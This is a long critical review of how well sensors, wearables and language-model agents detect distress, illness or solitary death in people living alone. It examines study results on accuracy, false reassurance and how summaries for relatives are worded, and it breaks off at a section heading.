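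The alarms may come too late to prevent solitary deaths, which is what officials usually say these systems do. Choi, Choi and Ham (2024), in *Analyzing energy consumption patterns for solitary death in single-person elderly households*, state that Seoul's technology is limited to detection within three days after a death. This is plausible given a limit of up to 50 hours, plus the time an officer takes to respond. Choi and colleagues therefore analysed electricity and light data from homes where people had died, looking for changes in daily life before the death. Such changes would be more useful than a lack of activity, but routines also change for many people who don't die, so researchers would also have to show that a system could tell the two apart.

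The definition of a lonely death can make an alarm look more protective than it is. A researcher in The Korea Times' *She studies lonely deaths — and shared her door code with a neighbor* (2026) counts a death as lonely only if the person had virtually no social connections and nobody found the body for at least three days. If an alarm brings an officer to the door on the second day, the death doesn't count as lonely, even if the resident died immediately. The earlier discovery matters to families and neighbours, but it doesn't save the resident's life.

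Seoul has also used motion sensors to monitor older people living alone. Seoul Solution's *Seoul Expands Untact IoT Care Service that Saved Lives of the Elderly* (2020) reports 135 dangerous situations, including one in which staff found an unconscious person and got them to hospital. This is evidence that the sensors sometimes help. Asia Business Daily's *Seoul City Expands IoT Non-Face-to-Face Care Service for Elderly Living Alone* reports that none of the service's users had died a solitary death, but this is weaker evidence because such deaths are rare. With 3,924 deaths a year among roughly 6.6 million people living alone, the rate is less than one per 1,000 people a year. The service's users were probably at higher risk, but without a comparison group of similar people, nobody can tell how many deaths to expect.

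A district's account of a single case can be just as hard to interpret. One March morning in Songpa, a device reported no activity in an 86-year-old's home. Asia Business Daily's *What Makes Songpa-gu's 'Solitary Death Response' Shine?* describes the case both as detecting signs of a solitary death and as preventing such deaths. A useful record would state whether the person was alive when staff arrived and how long they had been in trouble.

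All these figures start from alarms, so they can show how many alarms were false but not how many emergencies the sensors missed. To measure the miss rate, a city would have to start from the people who died or lay injured in monitored homes and check whether an alarm had gone off in time. *10명 중 1명 공적 지원받았는데도 ‘지키진 못했다’* (구, 2026), a Korean newspaper investigation, takes a similar approach to support in general. It reports that one in ten people who died in isolation had been receiving public support, and opens with an unemployed man in his fifties in Busan, ill with cirrhosis and diabetes, whom an official telephoned once a week. His case involved checks by a person rather than a sensor, but a similar review of deaths and injuries in homes with smart plugs would show how often a lamp, a television or a 50-hour limit had delayed or prevented an alarm.

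## Language models that interpret sensor data

A language model can return a sentence, such as "She has been withdrawing from people since the weekend", whereas a conventional model returns a number, such as a risk score for depression. Developers can use a language model without first training it on labelled sensor data. Many readers will find the sentence easier to understand than a score, but both need checking against reference labels.

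### Three ways to give a model the data

Suppose a woman's phone records 400 steps and 23 hours at home on Tuesday, and someone asks a language model whether she is low.

In the simplest design, software turns sensor readings into a text summary and the model answers in one step. The developer decides in advance what the summary contains. If it lists only one day's totals, the model cannot determine whether 400 steps is unusual for that person.

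Other systems let the model write a program, run it and read the result. *PULSE* gives the examples of PHIA, which answers questions about wearable data, and GLOSS, which explores phone and wearable data more openly. Such a system could compute the woman's average for the past ten Tuesdays, but the program might contain a mistake, such as counting steps twice when both her phone and her watch recorded them.

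In the third design, an agent chooses which data to query, using tools that the developers have written and tested. It might compare Tuesday's steps with her usual number, then check when she used her phone, then look for similar days in her past. This lets the agent follow up on anything that looks odd, but it can also keep looking until it finds something that fits its first guess.

Some systems divide the work further. *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes one agent that analyses the data, another that interprets the results using health knowledge and medical records, and a third that coaches the user.

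### PULSE: an agent that chooses what to look at

*PULSE* compared the first and third designs on the same people. It used data from a five-week study in which cancer survivors answered three surveys a day and wrote short diary entries about what was affecting their feelings. The comparison covered 50 participants picked at random from the 399 with enough data. These 50 had completed 4,112 surveys, and most were women (90%) and white (94%).

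The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to answer four yes-or-no questions about each survey: whether the person's positive mood was high by her own standards, whether her negative mood was high, whether she wanted to change how she felt, and whether she was available for support.

The agent had eight tools. Four returned phone data as a daily summary, a timeline, totals for one sensor or a list of raw events. One compared a reading with the person's usual value at that time of day. The other three retrieved similar days from the person's past, their earlier answers about whether they wanted support and were available for it, and similar entries from other participants with those participants' answers. The agent typically made 6 to 12 tool calls per judgment, which took 30 to 90 seconds.

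The researchers tested both designs with and without the diary entry for the moment in question, which gave four conditions. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Current diary | Design | Positive mood | Negative mood | Wants to change feelings | Available for support | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Fixed summary | 0.502 | 0.510 | 0.507 | 0.542 | 0.515 |
| No | Agent | 0.595 | 0.591 | 0.651 | 0.713 | 0.637 |
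| Yes | Fixed summary | 0.530 | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.552 | 0.601 |
| Yes | Agent | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.743 | 0.722 | 0.725 |

Without a diary, the fixed summary did little better than guessing, as did two conventional models trained on phone data alone (0.505 and 0.510). The agent did clearly better. This may be because it chose its own queries, or because it had access to comparisons with the person's baseline and details of earlier days that the fixed summary left out. The researchers did not test these differences separately.

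The 0.637 also does not show how well passive data works alone, because the agent could look up what the person had said on earlier days, even though it had no diary entry for the current moment.

For negative mood, the published figures imply a miss rate that *PULSE* does not state. With the diary, the agent's false-positive rate was 16.9%, so its specificity was 83.1%. Its sensitivity then follows from the balanced accuracy:

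sensitivity = 2 × 0.716 − 0.831 ≈ 0.60

By this derivation, the agent missed about 40% of the moments when negative mood was high, even though it could read what the person had just written. Negative mood was high in about 32% of surveys. Out of every 1,000 surveys, the agent would therefore report that negative mood was not high in about 694, and it would be wrong in about 126 of those. That is a false omission rate of 18%, compared with 32% if it never reported high negative mood.

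The researchers do not report the false-positive rate for negative mood without the diary. If that rate was also 16.9%, the agent missed about 65% of the moments of negative mood.

Pooling everyone's surveys makes some of the results look better. When the researchers scored each person separately, the agent's average balanced accuracy for availability fell from 0.722 to 0.603, so much of the pooled result probably came from distinguishing people who were usually available from those who weren't. For negative mood, accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.716 to 0.704. Predicting the same answer every time for a person would score 0.5, so the agent did track changes within individuals when it had the diary.

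The agent also rated feelings on a numerical scale, where it overestimated negative feeling, with an average rating of about 6.2 compared with about 3.2 for people's own ratings. The typical error was 4.21 points. If the scale starts at zero, as the low average suggests, a program that always answered zero would have had a smaller error. A service that used these ratings would overstate people's distress. However, the agent's yes-or-no answers flagged high negative mood slightly less often than people reported it, and a service that used those answers would miss much of the distress.

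All 4,112 judgments concern moments when someone had completed the survey. The researchers want such a system to help when people do not answer, and they removed the diary to simulate this. But someone who ignores the survey because they feel terrible may also have left their phone in another room, which would affect the data it collects. The test therefore cannot show how accurate the agent would be when people do not answer.

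### Whether language models beat conventional models

*OAK-Mind*, from November 2026, estimates whether a student's symptoms have improved, stayed the same or worsened since an earlier questionnaire. Four separate agents examine sleep, activity, movement between places and phone use. Each compares data from the two weeks before the first questionnaire with data from the two weeks before a second one, at least 50 days later. Another agent combines the four accounts. A final agent estimates how the student would answer two questions about depression or two about anxiety at the time of the second questionnaire, and compares the total with the earlier score.

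The researchers compared OAK-Mind, running on GPT-5.4, with five trained models on two sets of student data. One was the four-year dataset on which conventional models had done little better than guessing when tested on a new year. Guessing among the three possible answers gives a balanced accuracy of 0.33.

| Task | Students tested | OAK-Mind | Best trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, first dataset | 124 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
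| Depression, second dataset | 40 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Anxiety, first dataset | 124 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Anxiety, second dataset | 40 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The language model did better than the trained models on depression and about as well on anxiety. With 124 students, however, chance could shift plain accuracy by about nine percentage points in either direction. In the second dataset, the lead in plain accuracy for depression (52% against 48%) is a difference of about two students. The trained models also had only 290 and 93 training examples, so they might match the language model if they had more.

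It is unclear how much the sensors contributed, because every system also received the first questionnaire score and the researchers did not test a rule that used only that score. The score is informative by itself, since a student who starts at either end of the scale can change in only one direction. Adding findings from the research literature to the agents' instructions raised balanced accuracy by at most four percentage points.

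The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the same information in a single prompt, without the separate agents. On three of the four tasks, its scores on all four published measures matched those of a rule that answers "stable" for everyone. The model had evidently answered "stable" for nearly everyone, giving false reassurance about the students who were getting worse.

Feng, Sun and colleagues found the opposite in *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models* (January 2026). They used 24,778 samples from 215 students. Each sample paired two weeks of phone data with a questionnaire score for depression and anxiety. The models used the first week of data to predict whether the score at the end of the second week would be normal, mild, moderate or severe. The main measure was macro-F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value for each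 level and averages the results across the four levels.

| Model | Macro-F1 | Miss rate for severe symptoms | Share of "severe" judgments that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (a neural network for sequences) | 0.58 | 51% | 92% |
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 with labelled examples | 0.44 | 62% | 44% |
| Qwen3-14B without examples | 0.18 | 100% | None given |

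The conventional models scored higher, but the test favoured models that could identify individual students. Feng and colleagues trained on the first 70% of each student's records, tested on the last 20%, and gave the trained models an ID for each student. Without the IDs, the Transformer's macro-F1 fell to about 0.29, and it detected only 12% of severe cases. With them, it had mostly learned which students usually had severe symptoms. The task was also easier than a true forecast, because the questionnaire covers the past two weeks, including the week already in the models' input.

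The language models seem to have relied on past answers too. GPT-4.1 and three Qwen3 models of different sizes all scored about 0.44 when they received labelled examples. Feng and colleagues think language models' ability on the task has plateaued. All four models may instead have mostly repeated the labels in the examples, a possibility the researchers did not test.

When given no examples, the models disagreed. Two Qwen3 models classified every student as normal, a third classified most as moderate, and GPT-4.1 classified almost all as mild. These models are now old, but *OAK-Mind* found that GPT-5.4 behaved much like the first two when given the data in one prompt.

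In *PULSE*, the best conventional model used phone data and the diary and reached a mean balanced accuracy of 0.664, compared with 0.725 for the agent. That model was trained on about 16,000 entries by other people but could not use the person's own earlier answers, which the agent could look up. In both this study and Feng and colleagues', the more accurate system also had more of each person's history. A fair comparison would give every system the same history and include a baseline that repeats the person's usual answer.

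Language models have a clearer advantage when the data contain words. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026) reports that language models can predict teenagers' depressed moods within days from text typed on their phones. Typed text can state what someone feels, so this result is no reason to expect better mood predictions from step counts.

### Health assistants for consumers

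Companies now sell this kind of interpretation to the public. In *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*, a January 2026 Washington Post column carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Geoffrey Fowler describes giving ChatGPT Health a record of 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements and asking it to grade his heart health. It gave him an F. His doctor disagreed and said his risk of a heart attack was so low that his insurer probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test.

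When Fowler added his medical records, the grade rose to a D. He then repeated the question several times and received grades from F to B. He also tried Claude, which gave him grades between C and B−.

The chatbots also relied on questionable data. Both gave weight to the watch's estimate of VO2 max, the most oxygen the body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and independent researchers have found that the watch's estimates are 13% too low on average. ChatGPT also treated jumps in Fowler's recorded resting heart rate as information about his health, although they occurred whenever he bought a new watch, which suggests a change in the device rather than in his heart.

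OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce such wide swings, and that the chatbot may weigh data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next. Anthropic said that chatbot answers normally vary. Both products were in early testing, and both companies say their products do not replace a doctor.

The test involved only one man, who was healthy, so the F was a false alarm and the test could not measure false reassurance in people who are ill. The cardiologist Eric Topol, whom Fowler consulted, warned that the same randomness could give unhealthy people "a false sense that everything they're doing is great". Someone with heart disease who disliked their first grade could keep asking until they got a B.

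Fowler encountered several kinds of error that need different remedies. A model can miscalculate a number or give a different answer each time it is asked. It can also offer one plausible explanation for data that have several, or express more confidence than the data justify.

### Wrong arithmetic

Software tools and newer models have reduced this error the most. *Bloom* (2025), which describes a coaching agent that reads Apple health data, found that language models could not calculate dates reliably, so it changed the agent's tool to let the model request "last week" and have ordinary code work out the dates.

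A year later, looking up values was much less of a problem. In *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026), a language model that read the data directly gave the exact value in 97.9% of 1,500 cases, and an agent that queried the data did so in 98.3%.

Simply adding up the readings in real wearable records can give the wrong total. In *AskWearables*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested their own product on ten invented people with known histories. Some had a phone and a watch that both counted the same steps, while others had missing days or a new watch. Nine language models each answered 100 questions about these people, such as how many steps someone had taken in a week.

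The models answered 83% of questions correctly when given the raw data and 82% when they retrieved data through tools. The developers' system answered 97% correctly. It uses a language model to turn each question into a structured query and tested code to calculate the answer.

Weaker models gained the most. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rose from 63% to 98%. Part of the overall gain arose because models reading the raw data sometimes hit their output limit before answering. With those runs excluded, none of the three frontier models in the test (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) improved significantly.

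The system did less well on questions its developers had not written. On answerable questions from PHIA's public benchmark, models using the system were right 50% of the time, compared with 56% for models reading the raw data. With a revised version, both groups scored 55% on new questions when the developers judged answers by the wording of the question. Models using the revised system scored 40% when judged against the benchmark's own answers, compared with 47% for models reading the raw data. Code can calculate a result correctly but use a different definition from the one the questioner intended.

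Small models that run on a person's own device can also invent numbers. *HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on public wearable data and highlights the results for 12. The smallest of those 12 gave a number without looking it up in 47% of cases, while most of the others never or almost never did. The HiMe platform compares each number in a message with the query that produced it, and the same check would suit any system that writes about someone's health.

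### Unstable answers

Tested code can make the numbers stable. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, the same query on the same data returns an identical result within the same hour. The system also starts a new personal baseline when someone switches watches, which would address the jumps in Fowler's heart rate.

A language model that grades a person's wellbeing from sensor data could weigh the same resting heart rate differently each time it receives it. A company would therefore need a fixed rule for turning measurements into grades, and would then have to show that the rule was right.

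Asking a model repeatedly and taking the most common answer also makes results more stable, but not necessarily better. *PULSE* ran the fixed-summary design up to seven times per survey and used the majority answer, but the design's gap behind the agent narrowed only from 0.131 to 0.126. If a model consistently misreads a quiet day, the majority answer will also be wrong.

Long conversations add another source of variation. Fowler found that ChatGPT did not retain his age and gender between conversations. In *HiMe*, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 98% of single requests correctly, but only 37% of five-request sessions had no errors in the answers or in how the system routed the requests.

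### Plausible stories about ambiguous data

A language model's account of a person's sensor data can be wrong even if every number in it is right, because a quiet day at home can result from either low mood or a cold.

In *OAK-Mind*, two versions of the system examined the same student's data, and both described worse sleep and some improvement in activity and movement. The version that analysed each kind of behaviour separately concluded that the student's symptoms were stable. The version that used a single agent for all the data wrote that the daytime gains "do not outweigh the sleep deterioration" and concluded that the symptoms had worsened. The student's depression score was zero both times. Either account would have seemed reasonable to a reader who did not know the score.

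The researchers published this case to show the advantage of separate agents, but they did not test whether the accounts in general matched the data. A correct final answer does not show that the account behind it is accurate, because a model can correctly output "stable" for a bad reason.

Liu and colleagues tested how well language models interpret wearable data separately from how well they look up numbers in it. For the interpretation test, models wrote a summary from the wearable data alone, and another language model scored it against the person's own reports of fatigue, stress and readiness for activity. The best summaries scored 46%. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered numerical questions most accurately (94%), but its summaries scored only 14.6%.

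The models may not be the only cause of these low scores. If heart rate and sleep do not reveal how tired someone feels, no model can infer it from them. The scoring is also uncertain. In *Query-Conditioned Graph Retrieval for Contextualized LLM Reasoning in Personalized Wearable Data* (2026), people who rated open-ended interpretations of wearable data often disagreed with one another, and a language model's rankings matched theirs only modestly.

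Newer models may help where the difficulty is in reasoning. *WearableQA* (2026) tested models on up to 500 days of data per person and found that most reasoned better about health than about the data itself. Even the stronger models did worse on questions that combined several signals than on questions about one, and judging whether someone is well usually means combining signals.

A model cannot determine an unrecorded fact just by reasoning more about the data it has. An agent with more tools may find that the woman also slept late and ignored two calls, but a cold would also explain those. Asking her would be more informative. In *PULSE*, adding the current diary entry raised the agent's balanced accuracy for negative mood from 0.591 to 0.716, a larger gain than came from replacing the fixed summary with an agent.

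### Unwarranted confidence

Fowler asked why the chatbots did not decline to grade his heart if they could not do it accurately. *ChatGPT, Claude Clash With Doctors Over Apple Health Data* (Ticong, 2026) notes that both presented their grades as meaningful summaries of long-term health rather than uncertain estimates. The answers came with general disclaimers, but a disclaimer attached to every answer does not help users identify the weak ones.

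Code can attach more specific warnings. If three of seven days are missing, Kodathala and colleagues' system reports that it has data for only four days, and the correct answer to a question about the week's total is "unknown". On benchmark questions outside the system's scope, models using it declined to answer 84% of the time, compared with 48% for models with the raw data. Some of these questions asked for a statistic such as a median, which a model might have calculated correctly from the raw data, so declining was not always more useful. The test also covered only numerical questions, so it does not show whether a model would decline to judge someone's mood when the data fit several explanations.

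A model can also state how confident it is, and *PULSE* shows that this carries some information. The agent rated its confidence in each judgment from 0 to 1:

| Stated confidence | Judgments that were correct |
|---|---|
| Below 0.65 | 66.9% |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | 74.1% |
| Above 0.80 | 82.5% |

A service could use these ratings to withhold the judgments with the lowest confidence. But more than one in six of the most confident judgments were still wrong, which is probably more than a family would expect from judgments presented with high confidence. The figures also average results across all four questions and combine alarms with all-clears, so they do not show how often a confident all-clear was wrong or how many of the bad moments received a confident all-clear.

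## Telling relatives how someone is doing

People can check a chatbot's reading of their own health data against what they remember of the week, but a relative reading about someone else's day usually can't. A daughter who reads that her father had a restful Tuesday can't tell whether he was relaxing or in bed with a fever. She may also decide not to ring him that evening, although the call might have revealed the mistake.

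Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, studied how families react to such summaries. They first interviewed 12 relatives of older adults and two older adults, and showed them summaries a language model had written from another older person's data. Everyone liked the format, and relatives expected more peace of mind. But some relatives felt uneasy about glancing at a summary and assuming all was well, and several checked the account against what they knew. One said that a busy morning would be unusual for her grandmother, who was normally active in the early afternoon. This kind of check can catch a summary that describes something out of character, but it is little help if the summary wrongly reports an ordinary day.

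### Three months of summaries from a mother to her son

The researchers then followed one mother and her son. The mother was 81, healthy and independent, and lived alone with her dog in a retirement community 20 minutes from her son. They spoke by phone on Sundays and emailed every few days. He mainly wanted to know that she was "up and alive" and had not fallen.

Li and colleagues gave a woman a smartwatch and put 33 sensors in her apartment, including on the fridge, the microwave and the doors. A language model wrote a daily summary from the readings, and her son received it at 9 a.m. The pair received summaries on 90 days, and she logged in on 96% of those days and he on 90%.

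At first the mother thought the summaries were inaccurate. When she went through several days with the researchers, she found only one factual error, about whether she had gone back to sleep after waking at 5:30 one morning. She mainly objected that the summaries made it look as if she did "absolutely nothing". One described her as mostly sedentary, with some light activity at home and in the kitchen. She had also walked the dog, and she worried that her son would think she never went out.

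The home sensors were all indoors, and the software turned each reading into a line of text. A trip to the kitchen could produce several lines, while a long walk produced only some activity near the front door and a step count. The model therefore wrote mostly about the kitchen. The researchers told it to always mention leaving and returning. They also gave it her 30-day averages for steps and heart rate, so it had some basis for calling a day inactive.

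The summaries improved but still missed some outings, including her daily dog walk at noon. The researchers then added her routine to the instructions and told the model to match it to the sensor data. After that, the system reported a nap on a Monday afternoon when she was at the doctor's. She normally napped in the early afternoon, and Li and colleagues think the model invented the nap from her routine and some motion recorded around that time. A researcher was reading every summary before release at the time, but this one still went out.

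The repair stopped the model from leaving out a walk but led it to invent a nap. The new error is more dangerous because it makes an unusual afternoon look normal, whereas the old one made her look less active than she was. If she had fallen in her bedroom after lunch, the same instruction could have led the model to report a nap.

The researchers changed the instructions again so that the model's output would show whether the sensors confirmed each routine. The output still had to include routines that the data contradicted, each with a warning. A sentence such as "She usually naps at one, but the bedroom sensors recorded nothing" could alert her son to a change if he read the whole sentence.

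Another error had no such technical fix. On a day when the mother was ill and felt miserable, the summary described her as restful. She had probably sat still for much of the day, and the sensors could not detect the reason. She corrected the summary by messaging her son through the system about her cough, fever and sore throat. He thought sensors that could detect such an illness would be too invasive, and saw the message feature as the solution. It worked because she was well enough to write. Someone with dementia, or too ill to open a laptop, might not have corrected the summary.

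In the same round of interviews, the son said he valued being told that his mother seemed in good health, with "no significant concerns" noted. But movement, heart rate and breathing data are weak evidence of good health, as her illness showed.

One pair cannot show how often such summaries give false reassurance. Li and colleagues deliberately chose a family with few care needs to see whether problems arose even there.

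The pair kept calling and emailing each other, and the son said that events from the community's calendar, which the researchers had added to the summaries, gave him new things to talk about. This is mildly encouraging, but the study does not report the number of calls before and after. During one busy spell, they cancelled their Sunday call and did not speak by phone for about two weeks, while the summaries kept coming. We can't tell whether he would have found time to call without the summaries.

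### Why accurate sentences can give the wrong impression

Li and colleagues built their summaries from two earlier systems. Vital Insight summarises sensor data for experts, and GLOSS uses several language models to answer open questions about such data. They cite factual accuracies of 91% for Vital Insight and 88% for GLOSS, and expected their own summaries to be about as accurate. They did not measure this, but relied on checks by staff and the mother's corrections.

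If about 90% of sentences are correct and errors are independent, most ten-sentence summaries would contain at least one error. All ten sentences would be correct 28% of the time at 88% accuracy, and about 40% of the time at 91%. Many of the errors would be harmless, such as giving the wrong time for when someone used the microwave.

A summary can also be misleading when every sentence in it is true. Suppose a woman goes to the kitchen eight times and leaves home three times, and a summary mentions only five of the kitchen visits. Its accuracy is 100%, because accuracy measures only whether the included statements are true, but a reader would conclude that she stayed in.

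Researchers could test the overall impression a summary gives by asking relatives to read it and answer a few questions, such as whether the person went out and whether she felt well, and then comparing their answers with her own. Describing a day of illness as restful would then count as a serious error, even if she had sat quietly all day.

### Google's Home Brief

Home Brief, which Google launched in October 2025, gives ordinary households a similar summary based on camera footage. Google's *Gemini for Home* describes it as a short evening recap of hours of footage, with video clips. It is a general household feature, but a daughter with access to her father's account could use it to check on him.

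In *Unexpectedly, a deer briefly entered the family room*, Whitwam (2025) describes testing the system for Ars Technica in a home with dogs. The system mistook one of the dogs for the deer in the title. On several occasions it also mistook a dog or an empty room for a person, and it once reported that no package had arrived although a clip was labeled "person delivers package". The software describes individual clips and then condenses those descriptions into an evening brief, so a mistake about one clip can carry over into the brief. Correcting the system reduced the false reports of deer, but Whitwam found no instruction that stopped it from reporting people in empty rooms.

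Whitwam still found that it labelled most clips correctly. Users quoted in Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature might be in need of an exorcism* (2025) were similarly divided. Two called their briefs "spot on", and one of them was impressed that the system recognised makes of car. Another said the brief described someone repeatedly entering the living room and sitting in a recliner on a day when nobody had been home. These anecdotes come from people who chose to post online, so they cannot show how common either experience is.

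When a system reports someone in the living room and nobody is there, the effect of the error depends on who should be at home. If the house should be empty, the report is a false alarm. If an older man lives there alone, it would falsely reassure his daughter that he was up and about, when he might be lying in another room.

Home Brief's reader can watch the attached clips, which is one advantage over the summaries in Li and colleagues' study. The daughter could see that the recliner was empty. But clips only help her check what the brief mentions, and a brief heard through a speaker has no clips.

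The product has changed since these tests. According to Google (2026), updates in late 2025 made the briefs shorter, improved how they describe people and helped the system tell cats from dogs. Since June 2026, users have been able to tell it about their pets by name. The release notes give no error rates, so they don't show how often the system still reports people who weren't there.

Cameras also miss things. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* says descriptions can include sounds such as a scream or a loud thud, but only after something visible, such as a person or movement, triggers a recording. If a man falls in a hallway outside the camera's view, the system may not record the fall or its sound.

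### How "no problem detected" becomes "she is fine"

Software that finds nothing unusual in a woman's data has made a narrow finding. The claim can grow as the software's output becomes a sentence, and again when her son repeats it to his aunt:

| Statement | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| The software found no unusual heart rate or breathing | She wore the watch, and its readings stayed within the usual range |
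| There are no significant concerns | The software also checked for everything else that would worry her family |
| She seems to be in good health | Any illness would have shown up in the data |
| She is fine | Nothing is wrong that only she could report, and nothing has happened since the data ended |

The son in the study received the second and third statements in a single sentence. The third also goes out of date quickly. His summary initially arrived at 9 a.m. and covered the 24 hours up to 8 a.m. If his mother had fallen at 8:30, he would have read at 9 that she had got up as usual, and the next summary would have come a day later.

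Even the claim that someone has got up can be wrong. According to one summary, the mother had woken at 4 a.m., but she told the researchers that she hadn't and suspected that a storm had frightened her dog into jumping off the bed. For a son who mainly wants to know that his mother is up, this error is worse than a missed yoga class, because the dog would keep moving even if she could not. In the same way, a pet's movement can stop an inactivity alarm from going off in an emergency.

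A safer summary would state what the sensors covered, what they missed and when somebody last heard from her. The account that upset the mother, which had her mostly sedentary by day and probably making breakfast in the morning, might be rewritten like this, with invented details:

> This covers 8 a.m. yesterday to 8 a.m. today. Someone opened the fridge at 7:10 this morning and used the microwave at 7:15. The front door opened six times yesterday, so she may have gone out, but the home sensors cannot show what she did outside. There are no watch data from 2 to 5 p.m. These records cannot show whether she feels well. The last confirmed contact was her message to you on Sunday at 6 p.m.

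The fridge and microwave are better evidence than a motion sensor because a dog can't use them, although a visitor could. The last line gives the time of a contact that no pet, visitor or faulty sensor could have produced. If that contact was several days ago, the son has a reason to ring, even if the rest looks normal. He would have to record his phone calls too to keep that line current.

This version is less comforting, and comfort is part of what families want. Li and colleagues used "your loved one" instead of "user" in the summaries to reassure relatives, who had preferred warmer language in interviews. A summary can be warm and still state the gaps, but "no significant concerns" should appear only with a list of what the software checked. After the invented nap, the mother suggested an even narrower report, writing that perhaps it should just say that she had woken up alive. Her son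 took this as a joke, but that claim would be more defensible than one about her health if the system had good evidence that she was the person who had got up.

### Whether relatives notice the warnings

A statement about missing data helps only if people read it and act on it. The mother logged in almost every day but did not notice several unusually low breathing readings until her son pointed them out, so people can open a summary without reading all of it. The son said he probably would have missed a change in her heart rate if a sentence had not drawn attention to it. A gap in the data may also need its own sentence near the top, because a reader could easily overlook a blank in a row of figures.

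Repeated warnings may lose their effect. Within the first weeks the son noticed that the summaries were much the same every day. He later said that they could sound alarming before explaining that nothing much was wrong, and that he was used to it by then. Whitwam became so used to false reports of people in the house that he would probably have ignored a correct one. Relatives could also start to ignore a caveat that never changes, which is a reason to keep the standing description of coverage short and give more prominence to new gaps, such as a watch that has recorded nothing since Tuesday.

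Relatives sometimes ask about gaps in the data. In the interviews, one granddaughter saw that the Wi-Fi had disconnected and wanted to know whether the device or her grandmother had caused it. But a researcher had asked her to think aloud as she read the summary, which encourages closer attention than a casual glance. A proper test would give some families summaries that include the gaps and others summaries that don't, then compare what the families believe and how often they call.

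### What the observed person can hold back

In Li and colleagues' study, the mother had about an hour each morning to remove sentences or stop the whole summary. If she did nothing, the summary went to her son. She removed ten sentences on three days and never stopped a summary.

Her reasons had more to do with how her son might interpret the information than with secrecy. Like the older adults in the interviews, she said she was happy to share everything. After the researchers told the model to explain unusual health readings, she worried that its emphasis on brief rises in her heart rate would alarm him, especially as her doctor had just found her blood pressure excellent. He was not alarmed, and liked having the changes pointed out. The researchers still softened the wording by telling the model not to present a reading within the normal range as a concern. She later removed a sentence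 about a spike that was higher than usual for the time of day.

Her control over the summary was also a weak way of correcting mistakes. When it described a day she was ill as restful, she left that in, asking why she would bother to take it out. She also left in the report that she had woken at 4 a.m. She made more changes when she had more time. While the notification emails were going to her spam folder, she logged in on only 79% of days. On the other days, the summary would have gone to her son without her seeing it.

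The opposite default, sending only summaries that she approved, would have given her more control. Her approval would also have told her son that she was up and able to use her laptop. On a day when she was too ill to look, he would have received nothing and might have rung. The misdirected emails would then have caused several false alarms, which may be acceptable in a family that can check by phone.

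A reader also can't tell when someone has removed a sentence. Partway through the study, the son realised that a short summary might mean his mother had cut something, and said he would be fine with that. A notice that she had removed two sentences would make the omission clear, but it would also invite questions about what she had removed. The family would have to agree before the first summary whether to include such notices, since either choice reveals something.

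Google lets only adult administrators of a home use Home Brief's camera features and choose which cameras to include. One user quoted by Android Authority turned off the indoor cameras after a day because summaries of what he and his wife had done felt invasive. An older woman whose son administers her account might have to ask him to do this. The brief leaves out activity from any camera with the features turned off, so if her bedroom camera is excluded, a quiet evening in the summary could be one she spent in the bedroom. The brief could show that this camera is excluded without giving the reason.

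## What happens when alerts and agents act

An alert helps only if somebody responds and the response leaves the person better off. *PULSE* acknowledges that accurate prediction by its agent does not show that acting on the predictions improves anyone's life. To test whether it does, researchers have to compare monitored people with similar people who are not monitored. Most trials of this kind have found little or no benefit.

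### Telecare and sensors for older people

The largest trial is England's Whole Systems Demonstrator. Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services*, followed 2,600 people with social care needs for 12 months. They randomly assigned general practices to offer either telecare or usual care. People in the telecare group received a base unit, a pendant alarm and an average of about four other devices, such as bed sensors, fall detectors and smoke alarms. The devices sent alerts to a monitoring centre.

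Over the year, 46.8% of the telecare group and 49.2% of the comparison group went into hospital. The difference was not statistically significant, but it became significant under one of two statistical adjustments. Death rates were almost equal (8.7% and 8.9%). Emergency admissions were slightly more common with telecare (0.65 per person against 0.57), but this difference could also be due to chance. The researchers had judged that a 17.5% change in the share of people admitted would be large enough to matter. The confidence interval ran from a 12.9% reduction to a 3.2% increase, so a benefit that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

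The trial provides less evidence about passive monitoring than its size suggests. Only 23% of the telecare group had fall detectors, and 10% had devices from the category that included movement sensors. Some people in the comparison group had pendant alarms. The researchers compared service use and deaths, not how many emergencies the devices detected, so we cannot tell from the result whether detection or the response was at fault. Hospital admissions are also hard to interpret, because someone found on the floor sooner may be admitted for good reason.

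Sensors have worked better where nurses are on site. In one randomised comparison in assisted living, nursing staff received alerts about possible illness and falls. Residents without the sensors lost walking ability faster. Their walking speed fell by 0.073 metres per second, more than the 0.05 that clinicians consider important. Health care costs did not differ between the groups.

Lane, Rantz and Skubic (2019), in *Translating Research to Practice*, describe sensors in six assisted-living facilities with 386 residents. Software compared each resident's heart rate, breathing, sleep and walking with the previous two weeks, and messaged nurses when something changed. For the alerts to work, the team had to repeat the training, hold staff accountable and phone them to explain what the alerts meant. A facility that bought only the sensors might not get the same results.

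Nurses who visit people at home have a harder task. *Acceptability Among Community Healthcare Nurses of Intelligent Wireless Sensor-system Technology* describes a system that sent nurses an alert once a day if an older person's behaviour had changed by more than 20% from the previous two weeks. Someone who usually goes to the toilet five times a day would cross that threshold by going seven times. The nurse would have to decide, perhaps many hours later, whether two extra trips justified a visit.

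### Phone monitoring in bipolar disorder

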